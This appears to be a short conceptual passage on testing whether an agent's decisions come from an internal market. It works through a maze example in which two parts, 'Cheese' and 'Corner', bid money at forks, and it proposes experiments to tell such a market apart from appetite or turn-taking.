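Suppose an agent with memory comes to the same fork twice. One part, Cheese, favours going to the cheese, and another, Corner, favours going to the corner. Each starts with 10 units of money. Cheese is willing to bid 8 each time, and Corner bids 6. The winner pays the loser's bid to the loser. Cheese wins the first auction and pays 6, which leaves it with 4. At the second fork Cheese can bid only 4, so Corner wins and the agent goes to the corner. If the agent used fixed weights, or weights that depended only on the current maze, it would go to the cheese both times.

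A switch from cheese to corner doesn't prove there is a market, because the agent might have eaten enough cheese or might be taking turns. A better test would vary the losing side's bid at the first fork. If Corner had bid only 2 there, Cheese would have kept 8 units and won again at the second fork. The agent eats the same cheese at the first fork in both cases, so appetite or turn-taking would lead to the same choice at the second.

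Money can also be spent on different decisions, so if Cheese pays a lot to win at one fork, it should lose influence over unrelated decisions and Corner should gain a matching amount. Researchers who can edit a network's internal values could look for a single quantity that gives a part more influence over unrelated decisions when they raise it, and that falls as the part uses that influence.

A system that weights its parts based on the agent's entire history could imitate any market. So calling a system a market is informative only if one number for each part, updated by what that part pays and earns, predicts later choices about as well as the whole history does.
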